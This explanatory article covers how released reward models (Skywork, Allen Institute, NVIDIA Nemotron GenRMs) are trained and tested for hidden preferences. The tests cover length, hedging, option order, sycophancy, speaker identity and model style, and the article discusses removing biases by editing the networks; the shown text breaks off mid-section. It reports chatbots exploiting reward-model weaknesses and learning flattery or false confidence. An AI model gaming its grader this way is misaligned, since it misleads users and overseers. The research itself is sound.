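# Inspecting released reward models for hidden preferences

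## What a reward model is and which ones the public can examine

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that answer. Chatbot developers use reward models in place of human judges because a chatbot in training produces far more answers than any staff could read. The chatbot learns to produce whatever scores well. If the scores favour long or flattering answers, the chatbot may learn to give them even though nobody intended it to. Since 2023, companies, research institutes and volunteers have published a number of reward models, which outside researchers can test by feeding them answers and seeing what raises the score.

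### From choices to scores

Training starts from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the answer somebody preferred. According to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), developers usually write guidelines under headings such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and crowdworkers interpret those guidelines when they pick the better answer. The developers then take an existing language model, called the base model, and train it further until the scores it gives answers agree with the crowdworkers' picks.

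Most reward models link numbers to picks by a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the predicted chance that people choose A is sigmoid(1.5), or about 82%. Equal scores give 50%. In training, the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the response the crowdworker chose. If the crowdworker chose A, the loss is −ln(0.82), about 0.2. If the crowdworker chose B, the loss is −ln(0.18), about 1.7, and the training update pushes A's score down and B's up.

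Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding 10 to both makes them 12.0 and 10.5 but leaves the prediction at 82%. Each preference pair compares two answers to the same prompt, so nothing in training fixes the general level of the scores from prompt to prompt. If a poem scores 3 and a piece of tax advice scores 1, an inspector therefore can't infer from those scores whether the reward model favours poems. An inspector has to compare answers to the same prompt.

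The second stage uses the finished reward model to train the chatbot, which papers call the policy. The chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, weighted by a small constant. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) set that constant to 0.01, and the training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) had no such penalty. With a weak penalty, the chatbot can move far from the starting model as it learns to score higher. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger chatbots increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller than the chatbot.

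Reward models also have a use that takes less computation, called best-of-N selection, in which a developer generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The Ultra engineers did this with an earlier NVIDIA reward model to pick the chat answers from which their chatbot first learned, so the reward model's preferences could have influenced the chatbot before reinforcement learning began. Other developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. The chatbot can still pick up any slant in the pairs, but there is no reward model to inspect.

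### Rubrics and automatic checkers

A dedicated reward model is one of several ways to produce a training score. For mathematics and code, a program can often produce the score by running tests or comparing the result with a known answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's account of a smaller chatbot, gives other examples of automatic checking. In one exercise, the chatbot works in a simulated office with 26 tools and five databases, and a program then checks whether the databases are in the correct state. In another, the chatbot summarises a document in a prescribed format. The engineers chose to reward only an exact match to the format, not the content of the summary.

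Open questions have no such test, and for these developers increasingly use a language-model grader, a general language model that scores answers by a written rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum over the rubric's criteria. For example, an invented rubric for a medical question might give 3 points for naming the warning signs, 2 for advising a visit to a doctor and 1 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 4 points out of 6. Anyone can read the rubric, but a network still judges whether an answer "names the warning signs", and Shan and Shao note that the rubric's wording and layout can shift the scores. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states that the move to rubrics comes with "a strong dependency on the quality of the verifier".

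NVIDIA's recent generative reward models (GenRMs) fall between these designs. A GenRM reads a conversation and two candidate answers, writes out its reasoning about the strengths and weaknesses of both, and then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. It is a dedicated reward model because NVIDIA trains it on human preference data for this one job. But it learns to match people's ratings on a fixed scale, so the rule that only differences between scores matter does not strictly apply.

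Developers disagree about whether the older one-number design is still worth using. The Nano engineers at NVIDIA hold that generative reward models generalise better and are harder to exploit. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained one-number models with only the Bradley-Terry formula. The best of their Qwen-based models, with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as judges, averaged 70.4 and 70.8. This does not settle the disagreement, because both judges date from 2024 and the benchmarks test how well a reward model ranks existing answers, whereas the NVIDIA engineers worry about answers that a chatbot has learned to write to get a high score. Liu and colleagues also found that gains on RewardBench, the best-known test of reward models, often failed to carry over to other tests.

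Current training mixes all of these. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* calls reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks "a standard stage of post-training", and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites several recent technical reports as signs that rubrics, generative graders and programmatic checks matter in large-scale training. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used checkers and language-model judges first and the GenRM afterwards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped single-number reward models altogether. DeepSeek uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and rubrics for the rest. The network under training does the rubric grading itself, so outsiders have no separate reward model to inspect.

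Developers who still use a dedicated reward model use it mostly to train open conversation, the part of a chatbot's work that no program can check. Flattery, political slant and product recommendations would also appear in open conversation, so the shrinking share of training that uses reward models matters less for hidden preferences than it might seem.

### What counts as hidden

A reward model has a hidden preference when some feature systematically affects its scores even though the model's stated purpose does not mention that feature, or rules it out. The effect must recur across many prompts, because one odd score is noise. The definition covers both accidental preferences, such as a bias from careless labelling, and planted preferences, which someone added deliberately.

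Christian and colleagues found that reward models gave lower scores to words for certain groups, among them "homosexuals" and "Jews", and they suspect this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. This preference was hidden because no developer had announced that a one-word answer should lose points for naming a group of people. By contrast, NVIDIA trained its Nano GenRM partly on synthetic safety examples and published a description of them. If the GenRM gives a higher score to an answer that declines to help with a dangerous request, the effect is systematic and some users will dislike it, but it isn't hidden, because NVIDIA told everyone to expect it. Whether a preference is hidden depends on what the developer has published, so a vague statement of purpose makes hidden preferences harder to identify. If the stated purpose is only "helpfulness", a developer can defend almost any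 preference as a view of what helps.

### The released models

Most released reward models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and data. In 2023, OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, published small ones there built on Microsoft's DeBERTa network. Later reward models are larger and mostly built on general-purpose language models.

| Reward model | Billions of parameters | Base model | Training data |
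|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (V1) | 8 and 27 | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | about 80,000 preference pairs |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 0.6 to 8 (eight models) | Qwen3, Llama 3 series | 26 million pairs, mostly without human checking |
| ArmoRM | 8 | Llama 3 | ratings on several separate qualities |
| GRM | 2, 3 and 8 | Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3 | public preference pairs |
| Allen Institute, Tulu 3 and RewardBench 2 | 8 | Llama 3.1 | for Tulu 3, a mix of public, synthetic and human-made pairs |
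| NVIDIA Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 70 | Llama 3.1 | HelpSteer2, human ratings |
| NVIDIA Llama-3.3 reward models | 49 and 70 | Llama 3.3 | HelpSteer3, human preferences |
| NVIDIA Qwen3-Nemotron GenRM | 235 | Qwen3 | HelpSteer3, votes from the LMArena site, synthetic safety examples |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra GenRM | 550 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, before reinforcement learning | an enlarged set |

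Many of these models are related to one another. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. All ten reward models that Christian and colleagues examined are built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 series. Finding the same quirk in ten such models may therefore amount to only two or three independent observations.

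The term "human preference" also needs care, because some of the labels may come from models. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues had people verify a core set, then had language models guided by those examples label the rest of the first million or so pairs. They then scaled up to tens of millions of pairs from more than 40 public sources with no human involved. At that stage, they kept any pair without further checks if their own reward model predicted its existing label with high confidence. This procedure saves a great deal of money, but it would also keep any prejudice that the old labels and the reward model shared.

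The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released its Tulu 3 reward model in 2024 as part of an openly documented training suite. *SteerRM* (2026) used it as a test subject, along with the institute's RewardBench 2 model and a GRM model. Also in 2024, NVIDIA published Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, announced that it ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard, and used it to train Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a chatbot that anyone could download. NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron-4 family, on its Hugging Face page, also includes a reward model. These releases contradict the June 2025 claim by Christian and colleagues, who drew their ten models from RewardBench, that "no major industry or nonprofit lab has openly released a reward model". The claim is more defensible if "major" meant companies like Meta, Mistral and Google, which the paper lists just before it.

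Since then NVIDIA has published the reward model behind each chatbot in its Nemotron 3 line. The Qwen3-based GenRM was used to train Nemotron 3 Nano, according to a copy of its model card on the site of the hosting company FriendliAI. FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026) reproduces the card of a successor, released on 11 March 2026 and used for Nemotron 3 Super. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest chatbot, NVIDIA's downloads include a "GenRM used for RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Whether NVIDIA counts as a frontier developer that has opened its reward model depends on how the frontier is defined. NVIDIA claims that Ultra matches the best openly available models, which is a lower bar than matching the leading closed products. An inspector can learn nothing from these files about the graders behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

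Even for Nemotron 3, the published weights are only part of what shaped the chatbot. To train Nano, the engineers had the GenRM compare each of 16 answers with its neighbours in a ring, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, and averaged each answer's scores. They then used a separate formula to add a bonus for brevity, with a further 0.5 points for the shortest answer if its quality score was in the top fifth of its group. They report that the chatbot's verbosity fell by 30% during training, with no loss of accuracy. Testing the GenRM alone for length bias would not reveal this bonus, which is described in the technical report.

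Ultra's GenRM can judge by written principles that the user supplies, so the same weights may rank two answers differently under different instructions. An inspector therefore needs the principles NVIDIA used as well as the weights. NVIDIA used the GenRM to train a chat specialist, one of more than ten specialist models, then trained the final chatbot to imitate each specialist in that specialist's field.

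The practical hurdle is size, since a network of 550 billion parameters needs a rack of expensive processors, while one of 8 billion runs on a single good graphics card. Hugging Face listed 387 downloads for the Ultra GenRM and about 116,000 for the full-precision chatbot it helped to train. Christian and colleagues' ten models range from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and none is a reward model that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3.

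## Tests that change one feature of an answer at a time

The simplest way to learn what a reward model favours is a paired test, which scores two versions of an answer that differ in only one feature. If padding a correct answer with extra explanation consistently raises its score across many prompts, the reward model favours length. Researchers have used paired tests, or similar tests, to look for preferences about length, hedging, flattery, the order of options and the identity of the speaker.

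### How a paired test works

An inspector picks a feature and collects at least a few hundred prompts, each with an answer. The inspector then makes a second version of each answer, changing the feature and as little else as possible, by adding a fixed phrase or having a language model rewrite the text. The reward model scores both versions under the same prompt, so the scores are comparable, and the inspector subtracts one score from the other. If the difference has the same sign for most prompts, the reward model has a preference for or against the feature.

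The size of a preference is harder to state, because every reward model has its own scale. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran five released reward models on RewardBench 2, a test made of good answers and worse alternatives. The average gap in score between the good and worse answers was 10.68 points for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3, 2.81 points for the Allen Institute's model and 0.005 points for OpenAssistant's old DeBERTa model. A half-point bonus for length would hardly matter in the Skywork model, but it would be about 100 times the average gap in the DeBERTa model.

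Inspectors tend to use the win rate, which is the share of answer pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher. A win rate of 50% means no preference. The win rate measures how consistent a preference is but not how strong, since a lead of a thousandth of a point counts as a win. To learn whether the preference is strong enough to make a wrong answer outscore a correct one, inspectors add a wrong answer to the comparison. Suppose a correct answer scores 1.5 points higher than a wrong one, which gives it an 82% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. If a feature unrelated to correctness adds 2 points to the wrong answer, the correct answer trails by 0.5 points and its predicted chance falls to 38%.

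Holding correctness fixed matters because most features worth testing are correlated with quality in ordinary text. Longer answers are often more complete, and confident answers often come from people who know the subject. Even a faultless reward model would therefore score longer answers higher on average, so a correlation between length and score can't distinguish a bias from good judgment. School mathematics is convenient for these tests because a correct solution stays correct whether it takes 100 words or 500. Any change in score when only the padding changes is therefore due to the added words.

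### Length

Length was the first of these preferences to be studied thoroughly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots on three sets of preference data: human judgments of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack) and conversations with machine-made labels (RLCD). Training raised the scores and made the answers longer on all three. To measure how much of the gain came from length, the team sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and compared scores only within each band. The shift to longer answers accounted for 70–90% of the improvement on WebGPT and RLCD, and about half on Stack.

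They then threw the reward model away and trained on a formula instead:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The formula ignores an answer's content and gives its highest value when the answer hits a target length. Simulated judges preferred a chatbot trained with the formula to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for a chatbot trained with the real reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Singhal and colleagues point out that the judges, themselves language models, may have preferred longer answers, so these results may overstate the formula's performance by an unknown amount.

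Researchers tried to remove the preference for length by balancing the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT this brought the correlation between score and length from 0.72 down to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD balancing hardly helped, and the correlation stayed at 0.62. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), by Lamparth, Fein and three colleagues, cites later experiments in which balancing the data, or splitting the score into a length part and a quality part, more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. The paper also reports that rubrics have the same problem. In one rubric-based training setup, criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers have more room to include what those criteria reward.

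Developers of newer reward models have curated their data against length bias, and Fein and colleagues tested whether this worked. They had a small Llama model solve each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184, so their lengths were similar. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be two or three times longer, averaging 477 words. A reward model without length bias should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often in its original and longer versions.

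| Reward model | Short correct solution beats the wrong one | Padded correct solution beats the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81.2% | 56.2% |

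The DeBERTa model is biased toward longer solutions. It can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they are of similar length, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when that one is much longer. The four newer models are biased against length. Padding a correct solution lowers their accuracy by 7 to 25 percentage points, which brings the Allen Institute's model close to chance. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection in the curation that removed the earlier bias.

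That explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by retraining these models without the curation. The 8-billion-parameter model asked to triple the length of each proof may also have introduced errors, and Fein and colleagues describe a check on the original solutions but none on the padded ones. Most people would also consider a padded answer to a school arithmetic problem slightly worse. Still, the design does establish that the newer models often score a wrong solution above a correct one because of padding, which no reader would want.

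Whether the overcorrection shows up also depends on the test. Across all the answers in RewardBench 2, score and length rise together for all five models, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.61, so all five appear to favour length. But when Fein and colleagues had a small chatbot write 64 solutions to each maths problem and compared the scores within each problem, the four newer models were nearly neutral, with correlations between −0.02 and +0.03. The penalty appears when somebody pads an answer well beyond its natural length. This can happen in training, because a chatbot can drift towards any length that raises its score.

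### Hedging and the order of options

Fein and colleagues used the same approach to test how reward models score answers that express doubt. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and "The answer is" in front of others. They stated in advance that an unbiased reward model should rank plain correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong, and plain wrong answers. This ranking allows a small penalty for needless hedging on a correct answer, but a wrong answer should score higher when it is hedged.

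All five models departed from that order. On four sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the rate at which a correct answer beat a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer included the hedge. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the others. Hedging a wrong answer generally did not raise its score either. On the maths questions, Skywork's Llama-based model scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain wrong answer in only 0.7% of cases. On one set of general-knowledge questions, however, the Allen Institute's model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

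To test whether a reward model penalises hedging even on questions it gets wrong, Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the model ranked the correct answer first without any hedging. A penalty limited to questions the model gets right could be defended, since hedging adds nothing when the right answer is plain. But on the maths questions it had got wrong, Skywork's Llama-based model still scored the plain wording above the hedged one every time. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to sound certain regardless of how likely it was to be right.

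Order effects are a less obvious bias. Chatbots were already known to favour certain positions in a list, but Fein and colleagues found no earlier work on order effects in reward models. They moved the correct option through positions A to D in multiple-choice questions and, in a separate test, listed the options in a sentence with the correct one first or last. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and its accuracy on maths questions differed by 37 points between the two placements. The newer models leaned towards the first. For Skywork's Llama-based model, the gap was 24 points on maths questions and zero on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. Few training prompts are multiple-choice, so this matters less than the hedging result, but users do ask chatbots to choose between things such as laptops, and the order in which they list them shouldn't affect the recommendation.

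### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with the user or flattering them at the cost of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) made it a standard concern. The researchers worked at Anthropic and had access to the reward model behind the company's Claude 2 chatbot, which outsiders could not inspect. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a common misconception and asks for comment, then compared the reward model's scores for a truthful reply and a reply that convincingly agreed with the user. The agreeing reply scored higher 95% of the time.

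People often repeat the 95% figure without explaining what was compared. The truthful replies corrected the user without explanation, while the agreeing replies were the best of 4,096 attempts, as chosen by another reward model. The two differed in persuasiveness and detail as well as truth, so the 95% doesn't measure the value of agreement alone. The agreeing reply usually lost to truthful replies that also explained why the user was wrong, though it won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. Paid human judges without internet access also did worse as the misconceptions got harder, which suggests that the reward model had partly inherited the limits of the people who labelled its data.

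Sharma and colleagues also studied the preference labels. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 preference pairs in terms of 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people picked an answer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature shifted the chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be picked. Unlike a paired test, which compares answers written to differ in only one feature, this method adjusts for the other features statistically, and it can only adjust for the 23 on the list.

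Later work has narrowed the claim that human labels teach flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three sets of human preferences and a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers validated the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several openly documented chatbots at each stage of training and traced most of their sycophancy to pre-training and supervised training, which precede preference training. Both results concern where a chatbot's flattery comes from, but a reward model can still give higher scores to flattery that originated elsewhere, so its scores have to be tested.

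Fein and colleagues ran such a test on current models, with a tighter design than the one from 2023. They took questions with known answers and added "I think the answer is" and one of the options to the user's message. They kept only the questions on which the reward model gave the correct option its highest score when the user offered no opinion. On those questions, favoring a wrong suggestion can't be a reasonable response to uncertainty.

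| Reward model | Sides with the user's wrong suggestion | Sides with the user's correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Allen Institute RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58.3% | 99.6% |

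Every figure in the middle column should be zero. The DeBERTa model accepts wrong suggestions as often as right ones, so its choice bears almost no relation to the truth once the user has suggested an answer. The Allen Institute's model is more clearly sycophantic, because it nearly always accepts a correct suggestion and accepts a wrong one more than half the time. The three Skywork models went through the same training procedure, so the spread between 24% and 43% must come from the base model or its size. The rate also varies by subject, as Skywork's Llama-based model accepted wrong suggestions on 51% of maths questions and on 12% of the questions in PlausibleQA, a general-knowledge set.

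The test covers only sycophancy in response to a one-sentence factual suggestion. It can't measure praise for a bad poem or support for a bad decision, because those cases have no correct answer to check against.

### Who is speaking

The same method works for features that should have no bearing on quality. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put a short statement of identity, such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man.", in front of an answer and left the rest untouched. They tested reward models they had trained themselves on public preference data, not released ones. This let them vary the data and the base model separately.

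The main case was a reward model built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and trained on upvotes from a Reddit forum for legal advice. When two copies of an answer differed only in the opening statement, the model scored "I am a woman." higher than "I am a man." about 90% of the time, and "I am black." higher than "I am white." 79% of the time. Copies with any of these statements also beat copies without one, by margins from 91% to 99%, so part of the effect may come from having a personal opening and not from the group it names.

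Because such win rates could come from tiny differences in score, Kumar and colleagues also put one prefix on the better answer and the other on the worse, and measured how often the reward model still ranked the better answer first. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points, from 79%, when the better answer had the man's prefix and the worse had the woman's. It rose by 5.8 points when the prefixes were swapped. The preference is therefore large enough to overturn some judgments of quality, though far fewer than you would expect from a 90% win rate. Seven base models, from 350 million to 13 billion parameters, all showed the effect when trained on the same data, which suggests that the data is the source. A change to the training data reduced the effect.

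Hardly any real answer opens by stating the speaker's race or sex, and Kumar and colleagues present the prefixes as a diagnostic tool. Their models also read both answers in one input, while most released reward models score each answer alone. The numbers can't be carried over to Skywork or Nemotron, but the same procedure can be run on those models with few resources.

### The writing styles of other models

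Chatbots wrote many of the answers in preference data, so a reward model may learn to favour the style of particular chatbots. Fein and colleagues tested for this with a correlation, because it is hard to rewrite an answer in Qwen's style without changing anything else.

Any language model can compute how probable it finds a given text. For a chatbot m, Fein and colleagues took the logarithm of the probability that m gives to an answer and divided it by the answer's length in bytes. Plain, predictable prose scores high on this measure with every chatbot, so they subtracted the median of the same quantity across nine other chatbots:

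style match with m = (log-probability per byte under m) − (median of log-probability per byte under the other nine)

A high value means the answer is more probable under m than under rival models. They computed this value for 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and correlated it with the scores of each of the five reward models.

The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value (0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model), but some chatbots had stronger ones. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers that resembled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Skywork's Llama-based model gave lower scores to answers that resembled those of the older Llama 2 chatbots, with correlations of about −0.2. Squaring the correlations gives a rough share of the variation in ranking that is associated with style: 1% for a typical chatbot and up to about 14% for the one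 with the strongest correlation.

These figures are weaker evidence than the paired results because they don't control for answer quality. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may write better answers than Llama 2, in which case a sound reward model would show the same pattern. The correlation also pools answers to different prompts, whose scores aren't comparable. The effect persisted when Fein and colleagues varied the statistics and the panel of chatbots, but none of those checks controls for quality. The finding is still relevant to whether a reward model might favour its maker, because a preference for one company's prose could arise unintentionally. From these numbers, reward models seem unlikely to simply favour the model family they were built on, since the scores of Skywork's Llama-based model correlate more strongly with Qwen2.5's style (0.25) than with Llama 3.1's (0.19).

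### Rewording as a control

A paired test assumes that the score would have stayed the same if the feature had not changed. For many reward models, that assumption is doubtful. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered pairs of better and worse answers from the RewardBench test in 28 ways that should not change the ranking. For example, they paraphrased the text, added spaces around punctuation, introduced typos, wrapped everything in quotation marks or appended an empty phrase such as "and true is true". They usually altered both answers in a pair, so any loss of style affected both equally.

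Wu and colleagues tested seven models that give a single number, three that write out a judgment, and GPT-4o used as a judge. All eleven lost accuracy under the alterations, and some fell below 50%, mostly under the more adversarial ones. The single-number model that led on the original RewardBench lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations. High accuracy on the original benchmark can hide this kind of weakness. In RewardBench's maths questions, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the wrong solution always puts it under a heading marked "Answer". Reward models scored above 95% on these questions. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy dropped as low as 73%, so the models had been judging partly by format.

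When a language model lengthens an answer, it also rewords it, and the rewording alone may change the score. A careful inspector would therefore include a control that rewords the answer but keeps its length, and count only the score change beyond the control's as length bias. Tests that add a fixed phrase, like the hedging and prefix tests, mostly avoid this problem. Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which roughly halved the loss on one of the harder parts of the benchmark.

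### Taking a preference out

Once a paired test has found a preference, the same pairs can help remove it without retraining. Before a reward model gives its score, the network condenses the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point h in a space with many dimensions. In most single-number designs the last step is a weighted sum, r = w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Fein and colleagues took the points for the padded answers and the points for the short ones, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction p, which runs from "short" to "long" inside the network. They then deleted the part of every point that lies along p:

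h′ = h − (p·h)p

Putting h′ into the weighted sum shows what this does to the score:

r′ = r − (p·h)(w·p)

The term p·h measures how far the answer lies towards "long", and w·p measures how much that raises the reward model's score. The same operation removes the bonus for long answers if w·p is positive and restores their lost points if it is negative, as in an overcorrected model, so nobody has to know beforehand which fault a model has.

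Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by removing a direction for length from the models. On the maths test, the share of padded correct solutions that scored above the wrong one fell from 83.7% to 46.6% for DeBERTa, close to its accuracy on short solutions, which is about chance. The share rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the Allen Institute's model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model. Accuracy on the short solutions hardly changed in the newer models, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 went from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing a direction for hedging almost eliminated the hedging penalty in all five models, and order effects shrank in some.

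Sycophancy was hard to remove. Removing the "agrees with the user" direction from Skywork's 8-billion Qwen-based model cut its rate of siding with wrong suggestions on BigBench from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model got wrong unaided, the share it corrected after a correct suggestion also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the Allen Institute's model on maths, the edit raised wrong agreement from 75.6% to 88.7% and cut useful agreement from 96.3% to 27.6%.

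Fein and colleagues explained the difference with a further experiment. They trained a simple classifier to tell two kinds of answer apart from the points h alone, then removed the direction it had used and trained another classifier. They measured success on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For length in the Allen Institute's model, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.509 after one removal, so a single direction held nearly all the information about length that the classifier could use. For sycophancy, the classifier had to separate agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. Even before any removal, it scored only 0.49 to 0.77, depending on the model. These networks represent the two kinds of agreement in much the same way, so an edit that removes one also removes the other.

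Even successful edits can have unwanted effects. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high"), the link between confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where the preference for confident answers had been informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* raises the more general worry that, because features such as length, flattery and confidence are correlated in preference data, suppressing length may make training push harder on the other two.

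In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) first tried subtracting points for every extra character. On one reward model, this raised accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% when the better answer was shorter, but lowered it from 95.1% to 93.5% when the better answer was longer. Their own method finds the units, under 2% of the network, that track five surface features and freezes them at typical values. It avoided the trade-off, partly because it had little effect, raising accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0% when the better answer was shorter. Chatbots trained on labels from the edited reward models still improved on most measures.

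In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Skywork team, tested five reward models on pairs of answers where style favored a different answer from the one people voted for. Three of the models ranked the pairs correctly only 20% to 34% of the time, well below chance. An edit to the final weights raised one of them from 20% to 56%. The method automatically selects the edits a new dataset needs, but only from a list of attributes that its users wrote beforehand.

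### Features nobody listed

Every method in this section starts from a list of features to test, and the lists differ. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) names length, bullet-point structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Shinoda and colleagues chose length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold type, so the two lists share only length. Kumar and colleagues tested only two sexes and three racial groups, so their results don't cover religion, age or nationality. Reward models had been public for about three years before Fein and colleagues looked for order effects in them, although researchers had long known of the same effects in chatbots.

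The choice of tasks also limits what these tests can find. Holding correctness fixed requires questions with known answers, so the best-controlled results come from school maths and multiple-choice tests. Developers, however, use reward models mostly for open conversation, a limitation Fein and colleagues acknowledge. Their five models are also small, and none of them is NVIDIA's.

Few methods are better than a paired test for checking a preference that someone already suspects. An inspector who suspects that a reward model favours its developer can write a few hundred product recommendations, swap the company's name for a competitor's and compare the scores in an afternoon. If the model instead favours a client that the inspector has never connected with it, the client's name won't be among those swapped, and the test will miss the preference.

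## Scoring every word and every opinion

An inspector who doesn't know which features to test can pick one question and score every possible answer. This works when the answers are short or come from a fixed list, such as the options in an opinion survey. Researchers have scored every word in the vocabularies of ten released reward models, compared some of the rankings with people's choices, and checked whose social and political opinions earn the highest scores.

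### One question and every possible word

Each language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2. The vocabulary includes words and word fragments in many languages, pieces of computer code, emoji and blank space. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score every token as a complete answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They took the idea from Bruce Dawson, who had shown that one can test a mathematical function on all four billion numbers in a common computer format.

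The search works because an inspector can give a reward model any answer, even one that no chatbot would write, and get a score for it. A chatbot doesn't score answers directly. It assigns a probability to every token as the next word of its reply, but that probability depends on how common the word is as well as how good an answer it makes. Christian and colleagues ranked tokens by probability in Google's Gemma models and found words such as "The" and "A" high on many of the lists, though they note that a different prompt might have given cleaner results. There are also far too many possible long replies to list, and a chatbot may refuse to answer sensitive questions.

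One developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data, which makes them useful to compare. Both are GRM models, one based on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and the other on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", followed by words such as "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model gave its highest score to "freedom" and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

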